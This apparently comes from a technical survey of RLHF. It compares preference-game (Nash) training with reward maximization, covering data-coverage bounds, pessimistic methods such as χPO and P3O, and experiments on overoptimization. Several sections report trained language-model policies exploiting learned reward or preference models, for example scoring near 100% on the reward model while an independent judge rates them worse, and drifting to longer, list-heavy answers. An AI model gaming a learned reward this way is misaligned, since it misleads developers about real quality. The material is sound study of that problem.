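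| Share of comparisons | Untrained models | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| High disagreement | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| High disagreement and wrong | 4.4% | 9.6% |
| High disagreement, wrong, and the oracle's preference stronger than 80–20 | 2.6% | 7.0% |
| Wrong at any level of disagreement | 34.3% | 19.4% |

Training more than doubled the share of comparisons that were both flagged and wrong, which is useful to developers who want to send doubtful cases to human raters. But the ensemble made far fewer mistakes overall on the trained models' answers (last row). Even among flagged comparisons, the error rate fell from about 44% before training to about 30% after. The policies learned to produce disagreement, which is related to error but not the same. About half of the ensemble's mistakes on their answers fell below the flagging threshold.

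The experiment also doesn't show whether ordinary preference tuning finds consistent or inconsistent errors, because the Follower wrote each answer for one particular comparison. A direct test would compare answers from a policy trained on P̂ with many different rival answers and check whether P̂ overrates the policy's answers against all the rivals or only a few.

When Formenti and colleagues froze the Leader and trained only the Follower, the Follower became worse at following instructions. Under IFEval's more lenient scoring, it met all the checkable requirements of 28.3% of prompts, compared with 35.1% for a Follower trained with a moving Leader. The researchers conjecture that a fixed Leader lets the Follower exploit quirks of that Leader's answers. This fits the calculation above, in which varied opponents cancel errors specific to a pair.

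They also compared their Leader with a policy trained by Nash learning on one of the five preference models. The oracle preferred the Leader's answers 54.9% of the time, although training had never rewarded the Leader for winning comparisons. The Nash policy may have exploited its preference model, but it also trained for only 63 updates with a limit of 512 tokens per answer, while the Leader trained for 500 updates with a limit of 1,500. Without a comparison with the starting model, the result doesn't show whether the game made the policy worse or only improved it less.

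## How much must the data cover for each objective?

The guarantees in the last section depend on how accurate the learned model is on the responses the policies produce. With a fixed dataset, this accuracy depends on how well the data cover those responses. Theorists have worked out how much coverage each objective needs. The preference game needs more than reward maximization because the data may cover a policy well but cover its rivals poorly.

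### Two coverage ratios

Suppose the reference policy writes both responses in every comparison. The single-policy coverage coefficient of another policy π is

C(π) = E[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], with y drawn from π.

The coefficient is one for the reference policy and grows as π favours responses that the reference policy rarely gives. For a policy that always gives the same response, it is one divided by that response's reference probability. For any policy, the coefficient is at least e^KL, where KL is the KL divergence of π from the reference policy, so a policy with a KL divergence of 10 has a coefficient of at least 22,000.

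Unilateral coverage concerns pairs of responses, one from the von Neumann winner π_W and one from any rival π. Its coefficient is

C_uni = max over π, x, y and y′ of [π(y | x) · π_W(y′ | x)] / [π_ref(y | x) · π_ref(y′ | x)].

The name refers to one player leaving the equilibrium while the other stays. Suppose the winner always gives A, and the reference policy gives A half the time, D rarely, and B otherwise.

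| Reference probability of D | Single-policy coefficient of the winner | Unilateral coefficient | Expected comparisons of A with D in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 2,000 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 2 | 20,000 | 1 |

The data cover the winner equally well in all three rows, but the last row contains only about one comparison between the winner and D.

### A reward-based guarantee

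Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that single-policy coverage is enough when the Bradley-Terry model holds. Their method, χPO, adds the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) to the log-ratio that DPO uses as its implicit reward. This amounts to maximizing reward with a KL penalty and a χ² penalty, each weighted by τ. The χ² divergence equals (C(π) − 1)/2, so χPO penalizes poor coverage directly.

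To see why this is the right quantity to penalize, let ε be the root-mean-square error of the learned reward on the reference policy's responses, ignoring any constant offset. Reweighting those responses to match π and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

average error on π's responses ≤ ε · √C(π).

A reward model with an error of 0.05 on familiar responses is therefore off by at most 0.07 on average for a policy with a coefficient of 2. For a coefficient of 10,000, the bound is 5, which may be more than the whole range of rewards.

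The χ² penalty grows faster than this error as coverage gets worse, so it can offset the gain from exploiting a mistake. The KL penalty is too weak to do this. With rewards between 0 and 1 and τ = 0.05, the KL penalty alone lets a response's probability grow by a factor of up to 485 million, as calculated earlier. Adding the χ² penalty lowers that limit to 21. A response that the reference policy gives once in 10,000 answers can then reach a probability of at most 0.21%, however much the reward model overrates it.

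Up to constant factors, the true average reward of χPO's policy falls short of π's by at most

ε · √C(π) + τ · C(π) + ε²/τ.

The second term is the performance lost to caution, and the third is the remaining overoptimization. Choosing τ = ε/√C(π) makes all three terms equal. A much smaller τ increases the third term, which is consistent with Rashidinejad and Tian's finding that χPO can fail when its penalty is weak.

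Since ε shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, the number needed for a given shortfall grows in proportion to C(π). The bound holds for every comparison policy π, including the reference policy, whose coefficient is one. With enough data and a suitable τ, χPO therefore can't do much worse than the reference policy it started from. If the data also cover the policy with the highest true reward well, χPO comes close to that policy's reward.

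The guarantee also requires that the policies training can reach include the optimum of the penalized objective under the true reward, and that the implicit rewards have a bounded range. Developers must also know π's coverage to choose the best τ. Otherwise, the bound grows with C(π) instead of its square root. If true rewards lie between 0 and R, the number of comparisons in the bound also includes a factor of e^(4R), which is 55 at R = 1 and about 163,000 at R = 3. Huang and colleagues attribute this exponential dependence to the Bradley-Terry model itself.

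Ordinary reward maximization does not have this guarantee. Without pessimism, the data required generally depends on the worst-covered policy that training could choose, and this holds for DPO even with its KL penalty. The result therefore applies to suitably pessimistic methods when a reward exists, and most reward-trained language models were not trained with such methods.

### A winner that the data cannot identify

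Huang and colleagues prove that even an equally cautious method cannot, in general, find a well-covered von Neumann winner. They construct two problems that differ only in the raters' true preferences (Theorem 7.1). In each problem, some von Neumann winner has a single-policy coefficient of at most 2. Yet for any algorithm and any number of comparisons, the expected duality gap is at least 1/8 in one of the two problems. This holds even if the algorithm knows that one of two specific preference models must be correct.

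The construction has one prompt and four responses, A, B, C and D. In both worlds, A, B and C each beat one another half the time, so the worlds differ only in how often these three beat D.

| Chance of beating D | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0% |
| B | 0% | 50% |
| C | 100% | 0% |

In World 1, always giving A is a von Neumann winner because A ties with every response. In World 2, the same holds for B. The reference policy gives A and B with probability 1/K each, where K is at least 2, gives C the rest of the time, and never gives D. Both winners then have a coefficient of K, and setting K = 2 gives the coefficient in the theorem.

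Every comparison in the dataset is therefore a coin flip in either world, and more data only confirms that A, B and C tie with one another. To see the cost, let p_A, p_B, p_C and p_D be the probabilities that a learned policy assigns to the four responses. In World 1, a rival that always gives D has a winning margin of p_B − p_C, and one that always gives C has a margin of p_D. In World 2, a rival that always gives D has a margin of p_A + p_C. The duality gap is the largest margin any rival can get, so in World 1 it is at least the average of the two margins. Adding the gaps for both worlds gives

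gap₁ + gap₂ ≥ (p_B − p_C + p_D)/2 + p_A + p_C = (1 + p_A)/2 ≥ 1/2.

The algorithm sees the same kind of data in both worlds, so it can't adapt its policy to the right one. In at least one of them, its expected gap must be at least 1/4, which means that some rival wins at least 62.5% of comparisons. The best hedge gives B half the time and C and D a quarter each, and its gap is exactly 1/4 in both worlds. The theorem's bound of 1/8 is weaker, and it becomes 1/16 on the scale used here because the paper's payoffs run from −1 to 1, which doubles the gap.

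Reward maximization is easier because the learner can safely ignore an unfamiliar response if a covered response is already the best. Suppose A has the highest true reward and the data cover it well. A cautious learner that avoids D and picks the best-looking covered response ends up with something about as good as A, whatever D's exact reward is. In the game, the learner can also avoid D, but its rivals can still use it. The learner then has to choose among A, B and C by how well each does against D, and the data don't include those comparisons.

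The idea comes from research on multi-step games in which two players act at the same time and one player's gain is the other's loss. *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) constructs two games in which each player has two actions. The first player wants a high payoff and the second wants a low one.

| Payoff to the first player | Second player's action 1 | Second player's action 2 |
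|---|---|---|
| First player's action 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| First player's action 2 | 0 in one game, 1 in the other | 0.75 |

Both players should choose action 1 if the unknown payoff is 0 and action 2 if it is 1. The data contain every pair of actions except the one with the unknown payoff, so they include the equilibrium pair of each game but can't distinguish the two games. Cui and Du show that no algorithm can guarantee a duality gap below 0.25, however much data it has.

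They conclude that no coverage condition weaker than unilateral coverage is sufficient for learning an equilibrium in general. They add that other minimal conditions may exist, since two coverage conditions can differ without either being weaker than the other. Their example doesn't directly apply to preference games, where swapping the two responses must turn a win probability p into 1 − p, so Huang and colleagues had to find new examples with this symmetry.

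### How much coverage is enough for the game

Cui and Du also prove that unilateral coverage is enough for a pessimistic algorithm to find an approximate equilibrium, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples. For a single decision with K actions per player, their bound is of order K · √(C/n), where C is their unilateral coefficient and n is the number of samples. The factor K makes this bound useless for language models, where K is the astronomical number of possible responses, so later results assume that a learned model generalizes between responses.

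In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues analyze an algorithm that keeps every preference model that fits the data about as well as the best one, then chooses the policy with the best worst case over those models and all rival policies. The policy's shortfall is proportional to √(C/n), where n is the number of comparisons in the data and C depends on how much a candidate model's predictions differ from those of the best-fitting model. C is the largest ratio, over all candidate models and rivals, of the squared average difference when the target policy plays the rival to the mean squared difference on the data.

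This coefficient, C, depends on which preference models the learner can choose from. If all the models that fit the observed pairs make similar predictions about unseen pairs, C can be small even without direct comparisons. In the example with Worlds 1 and 2, C is infinite because both models fit the data perfectly but make different predictions about D. The guarantee applies to the KL-regularized equilibrium, which approaches the original target only as the KL penalty weakens.

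Ye and colleagues doubt that real data meet their condition. They cite an earlier training run in which the average ratio of the trained policy's probability to the initial model's exceeded e^25, or about 72 billion. They also measured an average KL divergence of 456 between two Gemma language models, one of which had generated responses for training the other. Long answers easily produce such large values because small differences in each word's probability multiply. Ratios this large also weaken the reward-based guarantee, because C(π) is an average of them. χPO's bound would then guarantee little about matching a heavily tuned policy, though it would still apply to policies closer to the reference model.

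Theorem 7.2 of *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* concerns the original game without a KL penalty. The algorithm fits a preference model to the comparisons, then runs self-play with an added penalty on χ² divergence from the reference policy and returns the average of all the policies. The bound on the duality gap has the form

s(C) + C · (error from limited data),

for whichever C makes it smallest. Here s(C) is the advantage that the best rival has over the best rival within a χ² divergence of C from the reference policy. The error from limited data shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, provided the algorithm also has enough unlabelled responses for its updates.

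So the data need only cover some rival that does nearly as well against the learned policy as the strongest rival does. If D beats the policy 70% of the time and a covered response beats it 69% of the time, leaving D out of the data does little harm. In World 1, however, D beats B every time while A and C only tie with B, so the condition fails for a policy that always gives B. The condition is weaker than unilateral coverage, but developers can't check it from the data alone, because it depends on how strong the unseen rivals are.

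### Why coverage matters more in the game

Theorem 7.2's bound for the preference game multiplies the data error by the coverage coefficient C, while χPO's best bound for reward maximization multiplies it by √C. If C is ten times larger, keeping the same guarantee therefore requires a hundred times as many comparisons for the game, but only ten times as many for reward maximization.

Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) show in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* that a difference of this kind is unavoidable in a related setting. Their method leaves the language model unchanged. It draws many responses to a prompt, compares every pair using a fixed preference model P̂, and samples an answer from the equilibrium among them. Let ε be P̂'s root-mean-square error on pairs from the reference policy, and C_max the coverage coefficient of the worst-covered policy. They prove that the duality gap is at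 most 3εC_max, and that in some problems no algorithm can achieve a gap below εC_max/(2√2). They note that with a reward model, the best achievable loss relative to a comparison policy grows only with the square root of that policy's coverage coefficient.

At the same root-mean-square error, a preference model can be much more wrong about one pair of responses than a reward model can be about one response. Suppose the reference policy gives 100 responses equally often. If a reward model is wrong by 0.04 about one response and right about the rest, its root-mean-square error is 0.004. A preference model with that same error can be wrong by 0.28 about one pair, because the error is averaged over thousands of pairs.

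Hosseini and colleagues use such an error for their lower bound. P̂ predicts that one response beats all the others by a small amount, but for one of those pairs, the true preference may be either stronger than predicted or reversed, and the algorithm can't distinguish the two cases. The preference model's average accuracy is high in both. Yet with 100 responses and ε = 0.004, the duality gap is at least 0.14 in one of them, so some rival wins at least 57% of the time.

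### What a KL penalty changes

Several papers from 2026 show that a KL penalty can replace explicit pessimism in offline games. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) proves this for two-player games with unilateral coverage, and *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) extends the result to games with several steps. In both, the duality gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, where n is the number of samples. The penalty makes the objective curved around its optimum, so a small error in the estimated payoffs worsens the policy in proportion to the square of that error.

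Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, prove the same rate for games in which players' interests needn't be opposed. Developers can't check unilateral coverage in advance because it depends on an equilibrium they haven't found, so Chen and Zhang instead require the data to cover every possible response paired with responses from the reference policy, which developers know. This condition is easier to check but almost as demanding. When D has a reference probability of 0.01%, the new condition's coefficient is 10,000, compared with 20,000 for unilateral coverage in the earlier table.

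These faster rates all concern the equilibrium of the regularized game, so they don't contradict Theorem 7.1. In the theorem's two worlds, the reference policy never gives D, so an opponent that gave D would incur an infinite KL penalty. The penalty therefore excludes the one opponent that the data don't cover.

How much does a solution of the regularized game promise in the original one? Suppose its guaranteed payoff is within δ of the optimum. Rearranging the regularized objective shows that for every rival π′,

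P*(π̂ ≻ π′) ≥ 1/2 − δ − τ · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

The guarantee is weakest against rival policies that differ most from the reference policy. For example, a rival that always gives a response with a reference probability of 1% has a KL divergence of log 100, or 4.6, from the reference policy. Lowering τ strengthens the guarantee, but it also increases a factor in Chen and Zhang's bound, which equals e^(2/τ) for two players. The table assumes perfect optimization and unlimited data, so δ is zero.

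| KL weight τ | Guaranteed win rate against that rival | Factor e^(2/τ) in the data bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 7.4 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 4.9 × 10^8 |
| 0.05 | 27% | 2.4 × 10^17 |
| 0.01 | 45% | 7.2 × 10^86 |

Getting more than slight protection against unusual rivals takes a weight that makes the data requirement so large that the bound is meaningless. The exponential factor comes from an upper bound, so the true requirement may be much smaller. Even with the fast rate, developers who want the original von Neumann winner still need comparisons that show how it performs against its strongest rivals.

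### With and without an underlying reward

The reward objective needs less coverage, but Theorem 7.1 isn't a reason to prefer it, because the two guarantees start from different assumptions about the raters. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, neither of the theorem's worlds is possible. A, B and C tie with one another, so they would have equal rewards and would all do equally well against D, which isn't the case in either world. Under Bradley-Terry, the reward maximizer and the von Neumann winner are also the same policy, as long as neither a penalty nor the model's limits change the solution. Developers who want the winner can then use χPO, whose guarantee needs less coverage. The game needs more data only if the learner ignores the reward structure and allows for preferences that Bradley-Terry rules out.

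The guarantee that needs less coverage no longer applies if no reward function explains the preferences. In the theorem's worlds, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to enough data gives A, B and C equal rewards, so χPO leaves the reference policy essentially unchanged. If that policy gives A and B half the time each, D beats it in 75% of comparisons in both worlds. The resulting policy matches every covered policy on the fitted reward, but it does worse than the best hedge, which loses 62.5% of comparisons.

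Allowing for general preferences therefore requires more data, whichever method developers use. Real preferences may well lie between the two cases, close to a scalar reward for most pairs and far from it for a few. The coefficient of Ye and colleagues suggests that developers could then need less data than the worst case implies, if they can justify a preference model that rules out most of the possibilities. They would have to justify it from knowledge about the raters, because the comparisons collected can't show how people would judge pairs they never saw.

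Neither case makes the game a safer target in itself, since playing against every rival under P̂ gives the learner no information about what raters think of D. New labels could provide that information. In the theorem's example, a single comparison of C with D would identify the true world, because C always wins in World 1 and always loses in World 2.

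## Can pessimism protect a preference game from overoptimization?

Developers who can't collect more comparisons can still choose how to treat responses that nobody compared. Pessimism means choosing the policy that does best under the worst model still consistent with the data. In reward maximization, this keeps the policy away from unfamiliar responses. In a preference game, the most direct version of pessimism can make the policy give unfamiliar responses at least half the time.

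### Pessimism about rewards

Suppose the data show that response A has a reward of 0.6 but contain nothing about response D, whose reward could be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the fitted reward model happens to score D at 0.9, a reward maximizer will always choose D. A pessimistic learner compares the lowest plausible rewards, 0.6 for A and 0 for D, and always chooses A.

The general argument is short. Let V(π) be the true average reward of a policy, and L(π) a lower bound on it that holds for every policy. If π̂ has the highest lower bound, then for any other policy π,

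V(π̂) ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π) = V(π) − [V(π) − L(π)].

The learner therefore falls short of π by at most as much as L underestimates π. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) presents this as a general lesson, and it is why single-policy coverage is enough for rewards. The drawback is that pessimism replaces overestimates with underestimates, as *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) points out. If D's true reward is 0.9, the pessimistic learner misses D.

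Pessimism about rewards has also worked in practice, for best-of-n sampling, in *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026). They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. They then subtract a multiple of the network's prediction error from each response's score, because the error tends to be larger on unusual responses. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy with the plain reward model peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% when choosing among 512 answers. With the penalty, accuracy at 512 answers was 81.1%. Choosing by the penalty alone gave 80.3%, so most of the improvement came from avoiding unusual answers.

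In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) instead train the reward model against the policy, to lower the policy's score while still fitting the recorded comparisons. The researchers measure the policy's score relative to a fixed reference policy's because comparisons determine only differences in reward. On a summarization task, this method raised the win rate of best-of-n summaries against human-written ones from 32.0% to 39.2%.

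### Why the direct analogue fails

The corresponding objective for a game adds a second minimum, over every preference model P that fits the data:

maximize over π the minimum over π′ and over plausible P of P(π ≻ π′).

*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* uses this objective with a KL penalty. Gupta and colleagues use an example with three responses, without the penalty, to show what can go wrong. Raters always prefer y1 to y2, and the data establish this with certainty. Nobody has compared y3 with y1 or y2, so its chance of beating either could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

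Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities with which the learner gives the three responses. For any given preference model, the opponent's best reply is a single response, which leaves three possibilities:

- If the opponent gives y1, the learner ties with y1 and loses with y2. In the worst plausible model it also loses with y3, so its win rate is p₁/2.
- If the opponent gives y2, the learner wins with y1, ties with y2 and at worst loses with y3. Its win rate is p₁ + p₂/2.
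- If the opponent gives y3, the worst plausible model has y3 beating both of the others. The learner can only tie, by giving y3 itself, so its win rate is p₃/2.

The learner's guarantee is the smallest of these three numbers. The second is never smaller than the first, so the learner should maximize the smaller of p₁/2 and p₃/2. Since p₁ and p₃ sum to at most one, the best choice is one half each. The pessimistic solution is therefore (1/2, 0, 1/2), with a guaranteed win rate of 1/4. Always giving y1 would guarantee a win rate of only 0, because y3 might beat it every time.

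A learner that is pessimistic about rewards assumes the worst about y3 and avoids it. In the game, a pessimistic learner assumes y3 is bad when it gives y3 itself and good when the opponent does. Assuming transitive preferences would not remove this problem, although Gupta and colleagues attribute it to non-transitive preferences. Each worst case is compatible with a transitive ranking, one with y3 last and the other with y3 first.

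The standard of comparison determines whether a learner hedges. The pessimistic reward learner maximizes its guaranteed reward, while the game measures the policy against every rival, including one that always gives the best response. A reward learner would hedge too if it minimized its worst-case shortfall from the better of A and D. It would give D 40% of the time, for a shortfall of 0.24 whether D's reward was 0 or 1, whereas always giving A risks a shortfall of 0.4. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* includes an example in which maximizing guaranteed reward and minimizing worst-case shortfall lead to different choices.

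How badly does the hedge perform? If raters truly prefer y1 to y3 with probability γ, a policy that always gives y1 beats (1/2, 0, 1/2) with probability

1/2 · 1/2 + 1/2 · γ = 1/4 + γ/2.

This is 75% if y3 always loses to y1. The paper's formula, 1/2 + γ/2, would give 100% in that case, which is impossible because the hedge also outputs y1 half the time, and those comparisons are ties. The formula is correct only if γ is the amount by which the preference for y1 exceeds one half.

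The result gets worse with more unseen responses. If 99 responses have no comparisons, the same derivation gives each of them, and y1, a probability of 1%, so the policy gives an unseen response 99% of the time. If the unseen responses always lose to y1, a policy that always gives y1 beats this one in 99.5% of comparisons. The existing guarantees for this objective don't apply because they require unilateral coverage.

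### Restricting the opponent

Gupta and colleagues propose limiting the opponent to responses that the data cover. In the example, the opponent can then give only y1 or y2. The learner's guaranteed win rate becomes p₁/2, so it always gives y1 to guarantee one half. The learner could still give y3, but would have to count y3 as a loss, as under reward pessimism.

A language model can produce far too many responses to list the covered ones, so the general definition uses the preference models instead. Let π_data be the policy that wrote the responses in the dataset. A set of policies counts as covered, with a constant C of at least 1, if any two policies π and π′ in it and any two plausible preference models P₁ and P₂ satisfy

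E[(P₁(y ≻ y′) − P₂(y ≻ y′))²], with y from π and y′ from π′,

≤ C · E[(P₁(y ≻ y′) − P₂(y ≻ y′))²], with y and y′ from π_data.

In other words, preference models that nearly agree on the pairs in the data must also nearly agree on the pairs these policies produce. This holds if each policy gives every response at most √C times as often as π_data does, because each comparison involves two responses and the two factors of √C multiply to C.

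The guarantee, Lemma 3.2 in the paper, assumes that the true preferences P* are among the plausible models. It also assumes that any two plausible models differ by at most ε on average over pairs from π_data. The restricted pessimistic policy π̂ then satisfies

P*(π̂ ≻ π) ≥ 1/2 − 2√(Cε)

for every covered policy π. With C = 4 and ε = 0.001, it wins at least 37.4% of comparisons with any covered rival.

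The proof follows the same steps as the argument for rewards. The true win rate of π̂ is at least its guaranteed win rate, and no policy has a higher guarantee. The proof compares π̂ with the covered policy that, under P*, wins at least half the time against every covered rival. That policy's guarantee can fall below one half by at most the amount that plausible models disagree on covered pairs.

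Gupta and colleagues bound this disagreement in several steps that introduce the factor of 2, which a shorter proof avoids. Two probabilities differ by at most one, so the square of their difference is never larger than the difference itself. The average squared difference on the data is therefore at most ε, and by the definition of coverage, the disagreement is then at most √(Cε).

| C | How much more often than π_data a policy may give a response | Guaranteed win rate in the lemma, ε = 0.001 | Guarantee without the factor of 2 |
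|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no more often | 43.7% | 46.8% |
| 4 | 2 times | 37.4% | 43.7% |
| 25 | 5 times | 18.4% | 34.2% |
| 100 | 10 times | none | 18.4% |

These limits are restrictive for a heavily tuned model. Under the simple condition, a policy that always gives a response with 1% probability in the data requires C = 10,000, and the lemma then provides a guarantee only if ε is below about 0.000006. Gupta and colleagues show that a weaker condition can suffice if preferences are linear in known features, because data about some responses then provide information about others.

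### What the restriction gives up

The lemma gives no guarantee against alternatives outside the covered set, so the target is no longer the von Neumann winner of the full game. How much worse the new target is depends on how good y3 actually is.

| True chance that y1 beats y3 | (1/2, 0, 1/2) against y1 | (1/2, 0, 1/2) against y3 | Always y1 against y1 | Always y1 against y3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
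| 100% | 25% | 75% | 50% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0% | 75% | 25% | 50% | 0% |

The hedge is the safer policy by the original standard, which is the worst case over all rivals. It wins at least 25% of the time against any rival, whereas a policy that always gives y1 loses every comparison with y3 if y3 is good enough. The restriction therefore makes sense when unseen responses are usually bad. That is plausible for language, since most possible texts are useless as answers to a given prompt, but less plausible when a weak model wrote the dataset and rarely produced the best answers.

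The same loss occurs in Huang and colleagues' World 1. Always giving B solves the restricted game because B ties with the other covered responses, but D, which is not covered, beats B every time.

### P3O and PRPO

The restricted objective is too hard to compute when training a language model, because the learner would have to search over opponents and preference models for every policy it considers. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) avoids the search over preference models by proving an offline guarantee for a policy that optimizes the fitted model directly. That guarantee still depends on how well the dataset covers the policies involved. Gupta and colleagues keep the pessimism but approximate the objective, using an algorithm called Pessimistic Preference-based Policy Optimization (P3O).

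They first replace the covered set with penalties on the opponent:

P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + (1 − α)τ · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref) + ατ · KL(π′ ‖ π_data).

The parameter α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the opponent's penalty depends on the data policy. At α = 0, the objective is the KL-regularized version of the unrestricted pessimistic game. The language-model experiments set α to 0 because the reference and data policies were similar, and they set the penalty weight τ to 0.00001. At that weight, even an opponent with a KL divergence of 456 from the reference policy, the value that Ye and colleagues measured between two Gemma models, incurs a penalty of only 0.0046. A gain of half a percentage point in win rate would outweigh that, so the penalty hardly restricts the opponent.

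The best opponent under these penalties has an exact formula. It gives each response with probability proportional to

π_ref(y)^(1−α) · π_data(y)^α · exp(−P(π ≻ y)/τ),

so it favours responses that beat the learner. Substituting this formula into the objective leaves the logarithm of an average, which small batches of responses can't estimate without bias. P3O therefore uses the win rate against a comparator, an exponential moving average of past policies, mixed with π_data when α is above zero. Up to scaling and a constant, this is an upper bound on the intended objective. Training can raise an upper bound without raising the guaranteed win rate beneath it.

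Finally, P3O replaces the set of plausible models with a single preference model that starts at P̂ and changes during training. The working objective, with π̄ as the comparator, is

P(π ≻ π̄) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + λ · D(P̂, P),

where D is the average KL divergence between the two models' predictions on pairs from the data. The policy takes steps to increase this objective, and the preference model takes steps to decrease it. The paper prints a minus sign before λ, but the preference model would then move away from P̂. Only a plus sign keeps it close.

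At each step, the comparator moves 0.25% of the way towards the current policy. Because the comparator lags behind the policy, the preference model can reduce the objective by lowering the estimated win rates of responses the policy has recently started to give more often. The penalty limits this where the comparisons support those win rates. If the policy in the three-response example began to give y3 more often, nothing in the data would stop y3's estimated win rate from falling.

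P3O may therefore avoid y3 even at α = 0, but Lemma 3.2 doesn't explain why. The lemma assumes an exact solution against the worst covered opponent and a set of plausible models that includes P*. P3O's gradient steps may not reach a solution, its opponent follows the policy, and its adversarial model may never come close to P*.

Developers can also use this kind of pessimism with a reward model instead of a general preference model. Pessimistic Reward-based Policy Optimization (PRPO) is the same algorithm, but it computes P as σ(r(y) − r(y′)), and the adversary adjusts r. If developers use the log-odds instead of the win probability, the payoff becomes r(y) − r(y′), which is close to the relative score that Xu and colleagues use, except that the comparator changes.

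### A test with three responses

Gupta and colleagues tested the objective with the exact opponent, without the later approximations, on a problem small enough to solve by grid search. They used three responses and nine sets of true preferences. They varied the probability of y3 in the data from 0 to 20% and split the rest equally between y1 and y2. For each setting, they drew 500 pairs, labelled them according to the true preferences, and put an interval around each estimated preference. They compared the objective at α = 0.1 and α = 0 with the ordinary equilibrium of the estimated preferences.

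They report that the α = 0.1 version did consistently well, particularly when y3 was very rare and the true von Neumann winner seldom produced it. When the true winner often produced y3, the ordinary equilibrium could weight y3 correctly and perform strongly with even a small amount of data. They recommend α = 0.1 as a safe default because developers don't know in advance which case applies.

But the restriction at α = 0.1 is mild. The reference policy was uniform, so if y3 makes up 1% of the data, the opponent's starting probability for it is still about 25%, compared with 33% at α = 0. The opponent loses y3 completely only when it never appears in the data. The intervals were also just wide enough to contain the true preferences, and developers couldn't choose that width without knowing those preferences.

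The nine sets of preferences also test the method less severely than they seem to. In every one, y3 wins exactly half its comparisons on average, because it beats y1 by the same margin by which it loses to y2. Its share in the von Neumann winner varies only because the margin between y1 and y2 does, as the three-cycle rule implies. Four of the nine sets are enough to show the pattern:

| y3's share in the von Neumann winner | y1 beats y2 | y3 beats y1 | y3 beats y2 | Always y1 against y3 |
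|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 72.5% | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| 50% | 75% | 62.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 80% | 90% | 55% | 45% | 45% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If y3 never appears in the data, the restricted game leads to always giving y1 in all four rows. The last column shows how this policy does against y3. Ignoring y3 does the least harm when the true winner gives it most often, even though y3 seems most valuable in those cases.

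The scoring also doesn't reflect the harm in the first row. Gupta and colleagues score a policy by its lowest true win rate against covered responses, leaving out any response that makes up less than 5% of the data. When y3 is that rare, always giving y1 scores 50%, the same as the true von Neumann winner, even though y3 beats y1 72.5% of the time. The restriction would do the most harm if the neglected response beat both of the others and help the most if it lost to both, but none of the nine sets includes either case.

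## What happened when models were trained with each objective?

Detecting overoptimization in a real training run requires plotting both the policy's score under the learned model and an independent measure of its quality. Gupta and colleagues plotted these two curves for reward maximization and for a preference game, with both learned models fitted to the same human comparisons. Most other experiments compare only finished policies.

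### Five methods on two tasks

The first task was to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. The policy had 770 million parameters, and the reward model and the preference model had 3 billion each. The second task was to continue a conversation as a helpful assistant, with 8 billion parameters each for the policy, the reward model and the preference model.

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods. REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm, maximized the learned reward. Nash-EMA played the preference game against a running average of its past policies, and DPO learned directly from the comparisons. P3O and PRPO added pessimism by letting the learned model shift against the policy during training. The language model Gemini 1.5 Flash then compared each policy's answers with the starting model's, judging every pair in both orders.

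When scored by the learned models, all the methods kept improving, and REINFORCE did better than the two pessimistic methods, P3O and PRPO. When evaluated by Gemini, P3O and PRPO did better than REINFORCE, and DPO's win rate dropped substantially as training went on. On summarization, REINFORCE and Nash-EMA levelled off below P3O and PRPO, whose win rates held up.

REINFORCE clearly overoptimized on summarization when the KL weight was 0.01 or 0.001. Its win rate over the starting model stayed near 100% according to the reward model but fell steadily according to Gemini. Nash-EMA's main curve flattened without falling, but REINFORCE also levelled off at its best KL weight. Gupta and colleagues chose each method's weight by its results with Gemini, so the main curves show each method after tuning had removed much of its overoptimization. The paper also plots Nash-EMA at several weights, but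 it discusses collapse under weak penalties only for DPO and REINFORCE.

The best weights on summarization were 1.0 for DPO and 0.1 for REINFORCE, so the third final setting, 0.01, must have been Nash-EMA's. Near an even match, the same weight restrains the game about four times as strongly as it restrains REINFORCE, so Nash-EMA's 0.01 corresponds to roughly 0.04 for REINFORCE. The researchers tried weights ten times apart and couldn't have distinguished 0.04 from 0.1. The tenfold difference between Nash-EMA and REINFORCE therefore doesn't show that the game needs less protection.

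The paper is inconsistent about how far each policy moved from the reference policy. According to the text, REINFORCE had a lower KL divergence on summarization than P3O and PRPO, but according to a figure caption, the pessimistic methods had the lower divergence.

### Longer answers and the choice of judge

On the helpfulness task, P3O and PRPO beat every baseline except Nash-EMA head to head. Nash-EMA and REINFORCE both gave answers about 40–50% longer than those of P3O and PRPO. Over half of Nash-EMA's answers and nearly all of REINFORCE's were lists, while P3O and PRPO stayed closer to the share of lists in the training data. The settings limited answers to 128 tokens (the unit is presumed), so they might otherwise have been even longer.

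In one of the paper's hand-picked examples, a user had asked about the world's largest lake, received links to photos and thanked the assistant. The starting model and P3O replied with a short pleasantry. Nash-EMA wrote a paragraph about the area, depth and islands of the Caspian Sea, and REINFORCE added several bold sentences about another lake.

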